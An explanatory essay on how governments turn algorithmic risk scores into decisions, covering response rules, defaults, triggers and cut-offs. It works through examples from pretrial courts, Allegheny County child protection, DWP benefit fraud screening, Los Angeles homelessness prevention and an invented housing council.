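# From algorithmic recommendation to public policy: who decides, what consequence follows, and who answers for it

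## What stands between an algorithm's output and a government decision?

Public authorities in many countries use algorithms to score, rank or classify the people they deal with. Courts score defendants on how likely they are to miss a hearing, benefits agencies score payment requests on how likely they are to be fraudulent, and Los Angeles County lists residents by their risk of becoming homeless. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use such tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

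A system's output is whatever it produces about a case, such as a score, flag, ranking or classification. The output has no effect on anyone until an authority acts on it, and that action is the response. People have to choose the response, and some choose it long before the case exists.

### One case from data to appeal

Northfield, an invented council, lets homes to 1,000 households. A supplier has built a model from ten years of the council's records of rent payments, benefits and repairs. The model estimates the chance that a household will fall three months behind on rent within a year. For Maria, a tenant who has paid late twice since spring, the estimate is 34%.

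The council's housing committee has decided that every household scoring 30% or above must attend a tenancy interview. The 30% is a cut-off, the score at which the response changes. "At 30% or above, interview" is a response rule, a general rule that links outputs to responses. Many authorities have such rules without writing them down. The software applies the rule and displays "Invite Maria to interview" on a housing officer's screen. An output that names an action is a recommendation. The committee has also set a default, a response that takes effect unless an official acts to change it. If nobody acts on Maria's case for ten working days, the system posts the invitation automatically.

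An officer opens the file on day six and sees that Maria has changed jobs and that her new payday falls just after rent day. He could override the recommendation and move her payment date, but he has forty other files that week and lets the recommendation stand. Maria loses half a day's wages to attend an interview and leaves with a repayment plan. When she misses one instalment, the council serves notice to end her tenancy. She can ask a second officer to review the notice, and then fight it in court.

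Whoever hears her appeal will probably decide it on whether the council applied its rules to her correctly, and is much less likely to consider whether 30% was a sensible cut-off. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), guidance for public bodies that publish details of their algorithms, gives an invented example with a similar limit on appeals. A tool recommends school places for about 3,000 children a year, staff check the list and may override it, a director approves it, and parents have two weeks to appeal. Their appeals are likely to succeed only where the council has misapplied its admissions criteria.

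### The general rule and the single case

Two choices determined what happened to Maria, and people often confuse them in public debate. The housing committee decided in advance what each score would lead to for everyone. Anyone who makes that kind of choice, whether a legislature, minister, agency head or committee, is acting as a policymaker. The housing officer had Maria's score in front of him and decided what to do in her case. He was the case official, a role filled elsewhere by a judge, caseworker or police commander.

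*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two choices by using *Z* for the organisation's change of policy and *D* for the decision in an individual case. In a criminal court, *Z* covers whether the judge sees a score, how many risk levels there are, and which actions the judge can take at each level. *D* is the judge's order to detain or release one defendant.

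Keeping the two apart matters most when something goes wrong. If Northfield's interviews frighten tenants into leaving, the committee has to change the rule. Retraining the officers won't help, because they applied the rule as it stood. But if officers approve every recommendation without reading it, even a better rule will still catch people like Maria.

Data cannot settle either choice. A 34% chance of arrears is compatible with starting eviction proceedings early, interviewing the tenant, offering a grant, or leaving the tenant alone. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), a philosophical paper, makes the same point with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of rearrest. Judges use the score to help decide whom to detain. Long imagines officials using the same score to decide who receives a cash payment, and nothing in the score favours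 either use.

Setting the cut-off is also a choice about values, because where it belongs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Even one half, which looks like a natural choice, is well founded when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the model is correctly specified, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025). Often capacity determines the cut-off instead. Suppose Northfield can afford 150 interviews a year, and 30% is the score at which the list reaches 150 names. That is still a choice about values, since the committee could have hired more interviewers. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), a technical paper on setting cut-offs under fixed resources, describes the choice as "rarely neutral" and keeps the prediction model strictly separate from the rule applied to its scores. Authorities do not always record their reasons.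 Liu and colleagues studied the widely circulated grid that converts scores on the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, into recommended release conditions, and found it unclear how its thresholds had been chosen.

The case official faces a similar gap. Maria's 34% is an average over many tenants with records like hers, only some of whom have a harmless explanation. The official has to judge how much weight her new payday deserves.

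### Sanction, scrutiny and investment

Responses differ most in what they do to the person. A sanction takes something away, such as liberty, money, a benefit, a job or custody of a child. For example, a judge who relies on a high score to order pretrial detention keeps someone in jail whom the law still presumes innocent.

Scrutiny, meaning an investigation, an audit or a visit, burdens the person and can lead to a sanction or to help, though it does not itself grant or remove anything. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to select requests for scrutiny when people who have claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, ask for an advance before their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record of December 2025, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests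 to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. DWP does not show the employee a risk rating, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests without telling the employee which referrals came from the model. A claimant whom DWP turns down can apply again or appeal in the ordinary way.

An investment, or supportive response, gives people money, services, training or a job. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) describes a county team that picks people at random from a list of those at high risk of homelessness, phones or visits them, and offers them a caseworker and flexible cash. Participants receive $6,469 on average over four to six months. They do not need to have asked for help or received an eviction notice.

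An official label is a poor guide to what a person will receive. Liu and colleagues point out that "supervised release" before trial means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, whereas a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services under the same name.

### Wrong flags and missed cases

Any cut-off produces both false positives (cases wrongly flagged) and false negatives (cases wrongly missed). Suppose Northfield had run its model for a year without acting on it and then checked who fell behind.

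| | Fell three months behind | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (30% or above) | 60 | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Among the flagged households, 40% fell behind, compared with 10% of all tenants. The model therefore identifies households at higher risk, although most of those it flags would have been fine. If the committee lowers the cut-off to 10%, it might flag 300 households, catch 80 of the 100 that fall behind, and wrongly flag 220. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but increases wrong flags, and only a better model can reduce both at once.

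The data behind the Los Angeles model covered about 47,000 people. Of those the model placed at high risk, 24% became homeless, compared with 7% of the whole sample, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025). Roughly three in four flags were therefore false positives. When the response is an offer of cash, such an error means spending some money on a person who would have kept their home anyway. Few people would accept that error rate if the county used the same list to remove children from their parents.

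Whoever picks the cut-off also shapes the error statistics, because the cut-off creates the errors. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS had wrongly flagged 44.9% of the black defendants who were not rearrested (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). ProPublica got those figures by treating scores of 5 and above as "high risk", a division that Long notes COMPAS does not use. A cut-off of 8 would have lowered both percentages but missed more of the defendants who were rearrested. Long explains that a given score went with about the same frequency of rearrest in both groups, but black defendants in the Florida county that ProPublica studied had a higher overall rearrest rate (51% against 39%). Under those conditions, a single cut-off must wrongly flag a larger share of the non-rearrested in the group with the higher rate. Long concludes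 that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair and that the debate should be about whether the cut-off is fair, a view at odds with much of the literature on algorithmic fairness.

For real agencies, the table is hard to fill in because acting on a flag can change the outcome used to check it. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether the flag was right. If a grant rescues a flagged tenant, the flag later looks like a false positive. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), has a similar problem. It counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment, so a mistaken refusal is counted as a success for the model. On that measure, the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk. It was also more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although employees refused the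 two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. DWP has said it will retrain the model to reduce such disparities. Claimants whom the model flagged and an employee then approved waited a median of one day longer for their money. That is a short delay by the standards of fraud control, but it can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to pay bills.

### Advice to an official, or a decision without one

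Northfield's recommendation was advice as long as an officer might still read it, but if nobody had acted by day ten, it would have become an automated decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes, for instance by showing an officer a score or by making one decision in a series. The directive covers both. The guide counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision itself, but excludes software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because that takes no judgement. Courts and data-protection laws use their own tests to determine who actually made a decision.

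Official descriptions can leave it unclear which decisions people make. DWP writes that there is "no automated decision making" and that people make all payment decisions, yet in the same record it compares the waiting times of flagged claimants with those for requests "that are approved automatically". A person probably decides every flagged request, while many others are approved without human review. Reserving human review for cases where a claimant could lose money is defensible, but it also means that the model determines which claimants a person will examine. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, finds the same influence in tools that sort and prioritise work, where analysts keep their discretion but apply it to cases that the algorithm has already arranged. It also reports that, for one high-risk border-enforcement system, the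 register leaves unclear whether officers may ignore a flag or must act on it.

### Judging the tool by what follows from it

Suppliers usually test a model on old records and publish its accuracy. Liu and colleagues and, a year later, Raji and colleagues argue that this tests only the first step between a prediction and its effect, and that an authority that adopts a prediction tool has changed its policy and should evaluate that change as it would any other. They reason that telling an official that a risk is 80% improves the outcome only if the official acts differently and the new action works. A tool can therefore fail because officials carry on as before or because their new response does no good, and its accuracy doesn't show whether either has happened.

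Two education studies suggest that predicting which students will struggle is not enough to improve their results. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. Officials in both places had predictions about who would struggle, though the comparison is loose because the Wisconsin study was observational and its pupils were younger.

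By its own measure, DWP's model performs three times as well as random selection, but its reported direct savings are small compared with the £0.8 billion the department paid in advances in 2024/25 alone. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to members of parliament in which the department's most senior official put those savings at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. The official credited wider improvements in controls with preventing considerably more fraud.

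In Los Angeles, the main difficulty was reaching people on the high-risk list. During the pilot, staff tried to contact 1,620 of them and enrolled 335. Blackwell and colleagues found that 1.8% of those enrolled later used street outreach or interim housing, compared with an adjusted 6.2% of the rest. However, people who answer the phone and accept help may differ from those who do not, and the gap on the broadest measure of homelessness was small enough to be due to chance. A randomised trial should show in 2027 whether enrolment reduces homelessness.

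Both papers allow that prediction can sometimes be enough. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only the forecast because umbrellas work whenever it rains. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether it will help this patient, not just how ill the patient will become. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting who is on the brink of homelessness might be enough to decide who should get cash, if cash works well for nearly everyone who gets it. They also accept that an authority may have moral reasons to serve the people at highest risk first, even where others would benefit more, provided it makes that choice openly.

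Both papers set out a framework but report no new trial, and the work they recommend is laborious. An authority would have to link its records of scores, decisions and outcomes, which few do. Raji and colleagues observe that New York City publishes extensive material on its pretrial tool but not on how release decisions change with the score. An authority would also have to compare the tool with the alternatives, including a simple manual rule or a larger budget for the service itself. Northfield could start by hiding the flags for a randomly chosen half of its tenants for a year, then comparing arrears and evictions in the two halves.

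## How does a recommendation become binding?

Northfield's software would have posted Maria's interview invitation on day ten even if no officer had opened her file. The main ways authorities give an output this kind of force are, from least to most binding, a duty to consider advice, a table that pairs scores with responses, a default that an official can override, a trigger that releases money when a forecast crosses a set level, and a general rule drawn from aggregate findings. They differ mainly in how much an official must do to reach a different result.

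Staff may not always follow a rule that is called mandatory. Between 2016 and 2018, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, labelled its highest-scoring reports of child neglect "mandatory" for investigation. Staff investigated 61% of them, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from the county's Department of Human Services.

### Advice that officials must consider

The loosest instrument requires an official to look at an output but leaves the decision open. In 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed a law under which judges deciding on bail "shall consider" a defendant's pretrial risk assessment. A judge who reads the score and gives it little weight has complied. One statute can contain more than one instrument, and the same law also requires judges to release defendants they find to be low-risk without money up front. Some authorities require less. Chicago's police,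 for example, ranked people by risk but had no rule for what officers should do about it.

In Allegheny County, an algorithm's score is only advisory for most of the neglect reports, or referrals, that reach the child-protection hotline. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored these referrals from 1 to 20, and staff must run it before they finally decide whether to investigate. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, report that 72% of referrals fall in a group with "full discretion and no policy recommendation". The county keeps a history of every run of the tool, but a supervisor who disregards a score of 16 does not have to justify an override, because there is no recommendation at that score.

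A duty to consider a score also has little effect if officials decide before they see it. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff and calls were rising, so screeners began sorting referrals into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some in the least serious pile turned out to be high-risk when staff scored them, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the change, and the county had no monitoring that would have revealed it. The county said "we were lucky to catch the issue at all", and has since begun tracking the time from each referral to its score and to the screening decision.

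### A table that pairs scores with conditions

A response table adds a recommended action to the score. The best-known example accompanies the Public Safety Assessment, which a private foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed for American pretrial courts. The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and produces a flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

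For example, a 30-year-old man might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, no past jail sentence, and one missed hearing in the last two years. On the missed-court scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. His total of 4 converts to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 3, 1 and 1 for the same facts, and his total of 5 also converts to a score of 4.

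A local group, typically of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, sets the conditions of release for each pair of scores. It does this in a grid called the release conditions matrix, which has one score along each side and a response in each cell. For a man who scores 4 on both scales, one county could choose text-message reminders and another could choose weekly meetings with an officer, so the two would treat him differently while using the same algorithm. Local groups can also add exceptions that make the recommended conditions stricter for particular charges, whatever the scores.

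The judge still decides, but departures are now easier to see because the matrix lists a recommended action. In New Jersey, which has used the assessment statewide since January 2017, a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the recommendation must explain why in the release order. The local group that wrote the matrix may not have to explain its choices, so thresholds can go unexplained, like those Liu and colleagues found in 2025. The group can easily change a cell because doing so requires no work on the algorithm, and the change applies to every later defendant with those scores.

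### A default that a supervisor can override

For referrals at the two ends of its scale, Allegheny sets the decision in advance and lets staff change it. A high-risk protocol defaults the referral to investigation, and a low-risk protocol defaults it to none. In an April 2024 review of research on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives these criteria:

- The high-risk protocol applies when the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16.
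- The low-risk protocol applies when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older.

Official descriptions differ on some details. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the high-risk protocol as covering children aged 16, so the descriptions differ on whether it applies to a household whose only child is 16. It also states that only a supervisor can override the low-risk default, whereas *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) states that a screener can send a low-risk referral to investigation without a supervisor's approval. All the descriptions agree that only a supervisor can drop a high-risk referral and must justify the decision in writing.

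*The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool, illustrates the steps with a hypothetical family. The family has three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, and has been reported for alleged neglect of the youngest.

1. State staff classify the report. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect. This one alleges something less serious, so the county can choose.
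2. A hotline screener gathers details from the caller and from county records, then runs the tool.
3. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts the estimate into one of 20 scores, each of which covered 5% of the children in the test data. The three children score 5, 10 and 18.
4. The tool keeps only the highest score. Because that score is 18 and a child is under 16, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" and no number, and the decision defaults to investigation.
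5. Unless a supervisor overrides the default, an investigator visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigator never sees the score, and has 60 days from the report to finish.

If the eldest child had scored 17, the screener would have seen the score but had no default to follow. The low-risk protocol would not have applied even if the highest score had been 12, because the youngest child is under 7.

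The child named in the report scored 5, but the family counts as high-risk because of an older sibling. The ACLU objects that this treats families as "risky by association", and calculates that the household rule flags 33% of Black households and 20% of other households. The county required staff to assess every child in a household before it had the tool. That is a reason to score every child, but it doesn't settle whether to show only the highest score. Courts remove fewer than half of the children who receive the top score of 20.

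Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince provide the best figures on how often staff depart from the defaults. They compared neglect reports from October 2019 to March 2021 with reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool existed, and sorted the children in the earlier reports into the groups the later rules would have assigned them. The table gives the share of children in each group whose report led to an investigation.

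| Group | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low score, no default | 36% | 27% |
| Medium score, no default | 47% | 40% |
| High score, no default | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

The figures imply that staff departed from the high-risk default for about 18% of the children it covered, and from the low-risk default for about 19%. These are not formal counts of overrides, since staff may have investigated some low-risk families under other rules. Departures were more common under the tool's first version. Staff then declined to investigate 39% of "mandatory" referrals, though the county's 2024 review cites an earlier study that put the figure at about a quarter.

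Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated children in the top two groups at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the rate rose by 31 percentage points in the group with a default and by 1 point in the group where screeners saw only a number. Adjusting for differences between the children reduces the first rise to 21 points and turns the second into a small fall. This is decent evidence that the default affected decisions more than the score did, although children under the high-risk protocol also had higher scores. The county also changed other rules during this period, including how it handled new reports about families with open cases, and the pandemic began partway through. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from these changes.

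Rittenhouse and colleagues found a similar concentration when they studied race. After the county adopted the tool, the gap in investigation rates between referrals involving Black and white children narrowed by about 3 percentage points, mainly among the high-scoring referrals likely to fall under the default. Two of the three researchers helped design the tool, but the pattern is consistent with the independent evaluation.

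A default can matter just as much where no algorithm is involved. Until March 2019, if an Allegheny investigation reached day 60 without a decision, the county automatically opened a case for services. A change in state policy reversed the default, so that an investigation still undecided at day 60 led to no case. The share of investigations that led to a case then fell noticeably, at least at first.

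The tool remains in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense as a support for professional judgement but does not give the criteria for either protocol.

### A trigger agreed before the emergency

Anticipatory action is a humanitarian practice in which agencies and donors agree, before a disaster, which forecast will release money and what the money will pay for. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund tried it for monsoon floods in Bangladesh in 2020. The plan set two thresholds for the Brahmaputra at the Bahadurabad gauge. Agencies would start preparing when a global flood model showed a more than 50% chance of a flow that occurs about once in five years. They would start delivering aid when Bangladesh's own forecasters predicted, five days ahead, that the river would rise 0.85 metres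 above the official danger level. Forecasts crossed both thresholds that July, and the fund released about $5.2 million to three UN agencies.

People exercised their discretion before the season, when they chose the river gauge, the thresholds and the sum. The fund's leadership still approves the release, but reopening those choices while the river rises would defeat the purpose of the plan. The record is unusually good for a plan that leaves so little discretion during the season, because anyone with the plan and the forecast can check whether the money should have been released.

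The threshold also determines the average yearly cost. A one-in-five-year flood should release $5.2 million about once every five years, or roughly $1 million a year, leaving aside false alarms and missed floods. If the agencies had chosen a one-in-two-year flood, the average would be about $2.6 million a year. A donor with a fixed sum to spend therefore has a reason to prefer the rarer flood, regardless of what people in smaller floods need.

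When such a trigger is activated in error, some households receive help for a flood that never comes. This is a milder error than a wrong debt notice issued by a benefits agency's software. The UN fund was still acting on forecasts in October 2025, when it released $4 million each for Cuba and Haiti ahead of Hurricane Melissa.

### Estimates that become a rule for everyone

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer Covid tests than arriving travellers. Its government used a system called Eva to decide whom to test. Before arriving, travellers filled in a form giving their country and region of origin, age and sex. Eva used recent test results to estimate how common infection was among travellers of each type. It then assigned most tests to travellers of the types with high estimates and kept some for types about which it had little data. It updated its estimates each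 day with the new results.

For an individual traveller, Eva's output led to a swab at the border. Officials also consulted estimates based on the same results, grouped by country, when deciding which countries to put on a "grey list". Travellers from those countries had to show a negative test taken before departure. A finding about a sample of past arrivals thus became a rule for everyone coming from the same place. A border guard could not waive the rule for someone who had spent the month alone, and the only evidence about their own risk that the traveller could use to satisfy it was the test.

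Bastani, Drakopoulos, Gupta and colleagues, who developed Eva, estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had caught 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. That supports using Eva to allocate tests, but it is weaker support for the travel restrictions, whose value also depended on how much infection a pre-departure test prevents and how many trips it deters. The restrictions also changed the data they were based on, because once travellers from a country had to test negative before leaving, fewer infected people arrived from there. A low infection rate at the border therefore no longer meant that the rule was unnecessary.

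The government, advised by a committee of scientists, could add or remove a country at any time. Eva ran from August to 1 November 2020. Greece has since dropped its pandemic entry rules, so Eva now serves as a precedent for how officials might use border data in another epidemic.

### How the five compare

| Instrument | Speed | Discretion in the single case | Visibility | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
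| Duty to consider advice | As fast as the official | Almost complete | Low: ignoring a score may leave no trace | Easy in each case |
| Response table | Immediate once scores exist | Wide, sometimes with written reasons | High if the authority publishes the grid | Easy: a local group can redraw a cell |
| Default with override | Immediate, and inaction is enough | Real, but it costs effort | Mixed: overrides leave a record, acceptances may not | Easy before the response begins |
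| Agreed trigger | Days, ahead of the event | Very little | High if the plan and forecast are public | Hard once agencies have spent the money |
| General rule from estimates | Slow to decide, then applies to everyone at once | None for frontline staff | The rule is public, the estimates may not be | Quick for future cases only |

Tighter instruments can be easier to scrutinize. The Bangladesh trigger leaves officials almost no discretion, but an outsider can check it more easily than a screener's reasons for disregarding a score of 16. Looser instruments preserve discretion but can make it harder to see how officials use it. Before Allegheny had the tool, its staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk referrals and dropped one in four of the highest-risk ones, and no written rule explained either figure.

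The default is the hardest of the five to classify. The supervisor formally has full authority, and the written justification takes only a few minutes. But it is required only when the supervisor drops a high-risk referral, not when the supervisor decides to investigate. An authority that wanted a neutral default would ask for a sentence of reasons for either decision.

### Cut-offs that nobody voted for

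Each of these instruments depends on a number that someone chose, and staffing may have determined that choice. Suppose one of Northfield's two interviewers leaves and the housing manager raises the cut-off from 30% to 40%, which halves the list to 75 names. The change takes a minute in the software's settings. Maria, at 34%, no longer has to attend an interview, but she also loses the chance of a repayment plan.

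A year later, staff who handle hardship grants see that Maria has no flag and treat her as low-risk. By then 40% has become the council's working definition of a tenant in difficulty. The committee never discussed this definition, and the manager was only trying to match the list to the staff available.

Allegheny's case is less clear-cut. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county's stated aim in setting its first high-risk cut-off was to capture as many as possible of the families involved in fatal or near-fatal incidents, which had nothing to do with staffing. The cut-off flagged 24% of referrals and captured 60 of 123 such incidents, or 49%. Taken literally, that aim would justify flagging every referral, so something else must have limited the group to about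 a quarter.

Workload is a plausible candidate. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) assessed the tool against goals that included keeping workload reasonable. The stakes for staff are considerable. The county received 11,751 neglect referrals in 2017, and at 24%, about 2,800 a year would default to investigation.

The low-risk rule is an example of how such a number can change. In November 2018 it covered referrals that scored 10 or below and involved only children aged 12 or over, about 4% of all referrals. In late August 2019 the county approved a wider rule, with scores up to 12 and children as young as 7, and the software applied it from 26 October. A referral for an 8-year-old in a household scoring 12 previously had no default, but under the new rule the default was not to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince record the dates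 and the new criteria but give no reason for the change.

The ACLU argues that choices like these work as policy "without meaningful democratic oversight". Allegheny can answer this criticism better than most authorities because it held public meetings before launch, commissioned an ethical review and two outside evaluations, and published its criteria, which allows critics to debate them. But consulting people about whether to adopt a tool does not give them a say in each later change to its cut-offs. Northfield could close that gap with little effort by requiring the committee to approve any new cut-off, with a note giving the reason and the number of households that would move across the line.

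## When does a finding justify a sanction, and when does it justify investment?

To justify its 30% cut-off, Northfield's committee would need to compare how much an interview helps a tenant who is heading for arrears with how much it burdens a tenant who is not. The same comparison explains why a score can justify a grant but be far too low to justify an eviction. It can be written as a short formula, which is useful as long as the people applying it know what it omits.

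### The cut-off formula

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a true case, and C the harm of acting on a false one. An authority that acts on the flag gains B with probability p and causes C with probability 1 − p. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the authority should act when:

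p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of B to C affects the answer, so the unit doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose a tenant has a 40% chance of falling three months behind on rent, and the committee could either start eviction early or offer a grant. If the tenant would have fallen behind, eviction saves the council some unpaid rent, which the committee values at 1. If the tenant would have kept up, eviction needlessly takes away a home, a harm of 9. A grant is worth 4 if the tenant would have fallen behind and wastes 1 if not.

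| Response | B | C | Cut-off | Average result of acting at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction (sanction) | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | (0.4 × 1) − (0.6 × 9) = −5.0 |
| Grant (support) | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | (0.4 × 4) − (0.6 × 1) = +1.0 |

A score of 0.4 therefore justifies the grant but not the eviction, and so does Maria's 0.34.

Doctors have long used this arithmetic to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer devised it for that purpose. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys, to decide whether to offer an organ to patients in the standard sequence or outside it. The paper tries seven assumptions about how bad a missed case is, from a tenth as bad as a false alarm to nine times as bad. The cut-off falls from 91% to 10% across that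 range, with no change in the prediction model.

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the ratio of benefit to harm that an existing cut-off implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating every patient whose risk of disease is 5% or more, which makes sense only if leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly. Northfield's 30% cut-off implies that the good done by interviewing a tenant who is heading for arrears is about 2.3 times the harm done by a needless interview. When the manager raised the cut-off to 40% after losing an interviewer, the implied ratio fell to 1.5, although nobody had changed their mind about what an interview was worth.

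The formula works only if p is a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cut-off based on costs needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 40% of the people who score 0.4 later have the outcome. Many official scores only rank people. An Allegheny score of 18, for example, does not mean an 18 in 20 chance of losing a child to care. To use the formula, the county would first have to look up how often removal follows a score of 18.

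### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives or bears them. When a council evicts a tenant, the council gets the benefit and the tenant bears the harm. If the benefit to other people is large enough, the formula permits a sanction on very weak evidence. Suppose an agency values preventing a killing at 99 times the harm of wrongly detaining someone. The cut-off is then a 1% probability that the person will kill, and at that level the agency would detain about a hundred people to prevent one killing. Legal rights exist partly to rule out such sanctions, even when the total benefit exceeds the harm.

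Even a very high probability does not establish that a particular person deserves a sanction. Suppose 100 benefit claimants have identical records, 95 of them have hidden earnings, and the agency cannot tell which 95. With the eviction values from the table, fining all 100 gives (95 × 1) − (5 × 9) = 50, so the formula would justify the fines. But the agency would be fining five people because their records match those of people who cheated, and it would have proved nothing against the other 95.

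The formula also omits deterrence because it considers each case separately. A penalty may discourage people who only hear about it. An authority could add that effect to B, but a risk model does not estimate it.

Of the formula's omissions, officials notice the budget first. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) observes that a cut-off derived from the costs of errors stays the same however much capacity an agency has. If 210 Northfield households score above 20% and the council can afford 100 grants, the formula supports a grant for all 210 and doesn't show which 110 should go without.

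Finally, the formula compares only acting and doing nothing, but an authority can often check first. Suppose the 0.4 score is the estimated probability that a claimant has undeclared earnings, which an official can verify. Sanctioning without a check loses 5.0 on average. A reliable check would let the agency sanction only the 40% who have undeclared earnings, for an average gain of 0.4 minus the cost of checking. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) notes that agencies usually treat prediction as a cheap substitute for verification, and it studies how to divide a budget between checking people and helping them directly. It finds that the value of checking depends on how much uncertainty remains after the best possible prediction. But an official can check only past or present facts, so a home visit can't establish whether Maria will be in arrears next spring.

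### Which errors to audit

The choice of response also determines which mistakes an auditor should look for. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free toolkit from the University of Chicago that compares a model's errors across groups such as men and women. Early users complained that it offered too many measures and no way to choose among them, so the team and a group of policymakers drew up a "fairness tree", a flow chart for choosing a suitable one. One branch depends on whether the response is punitive or assistive.

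The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), written for the city's own projects, bases the choice of errors to examine on whether the response is punitive or assistive. A punitive response hurts the people it reaches, so the errors to examine are false positives. When the response is assistive, the harm falls on people who need help but whom the model misses, which makes false negatives the relevant errors. Each kind of response has several measures, and four of them can be calculated from Northfield's trial year.

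| Measure | Northfield's figures | Result | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 90 flagged of the 900 who kept up | 10% | Sanctions |
| False discovery rate | 90 who kept up of the 150 flagged | 60% | Sanctions |
| False negative rate | 40 missed of the 100 who fell behind | 40% | Support |
| False omission rate | 40 who fell behind of the 850 not flagged | 4.7% | Support |

If a flag led to eviction, an auditor would ask whether the model flagged more than 10% of, say, disabled tenants who had kept up with their rent. If it led to a grant, the auditor would ask whether the model missed more than 40% of the disabled tenants who fell behind.

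The branch is a sound starting point, but many responses do not fit either side. Saleiro and colleagues themselves recommend watching false positives when a response is very expensive, even if it is helpful. They examined both kinds of error in a model that selected police officers for training or counselling. Scrutiny can end in either a penalty or help, so it also needs to be checked for both.

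### High risk and high benefit

A risk score estimates what will happen if nothing changes. It doesn't measure responsiveness, which is how much a given response would change the outcome for a given person. Suppose a debt-advice programme would cut Tom's risk of serious arrears from 60% to 55%, and Aisha's from 30% to 10%. Allocating a hundred places by risk would give them all to people like Tom and prevent five cases of serious arrears. Giving those places to people like Aisha would prevent twenty.

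Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a second cut-off that takes this into account. For treatments meant to prevent a future event, it equals the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion by which the treatment cuts the risk. Suppose attending the programme is as bad for a tenant as a 6-point rise in the risk of arrears. The programme cuts Tom's risk by a twelfth, so the cut-off for people like him is 6% ÷ (1/12), or 72%, and his 60% risk is below it. It cuts Aisha's by two-thirds, so her cut-off is 9%, and her 30% risk is well above it. Nobody can observe these reductions in one person, so they have to come from trials on groups, as Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge.

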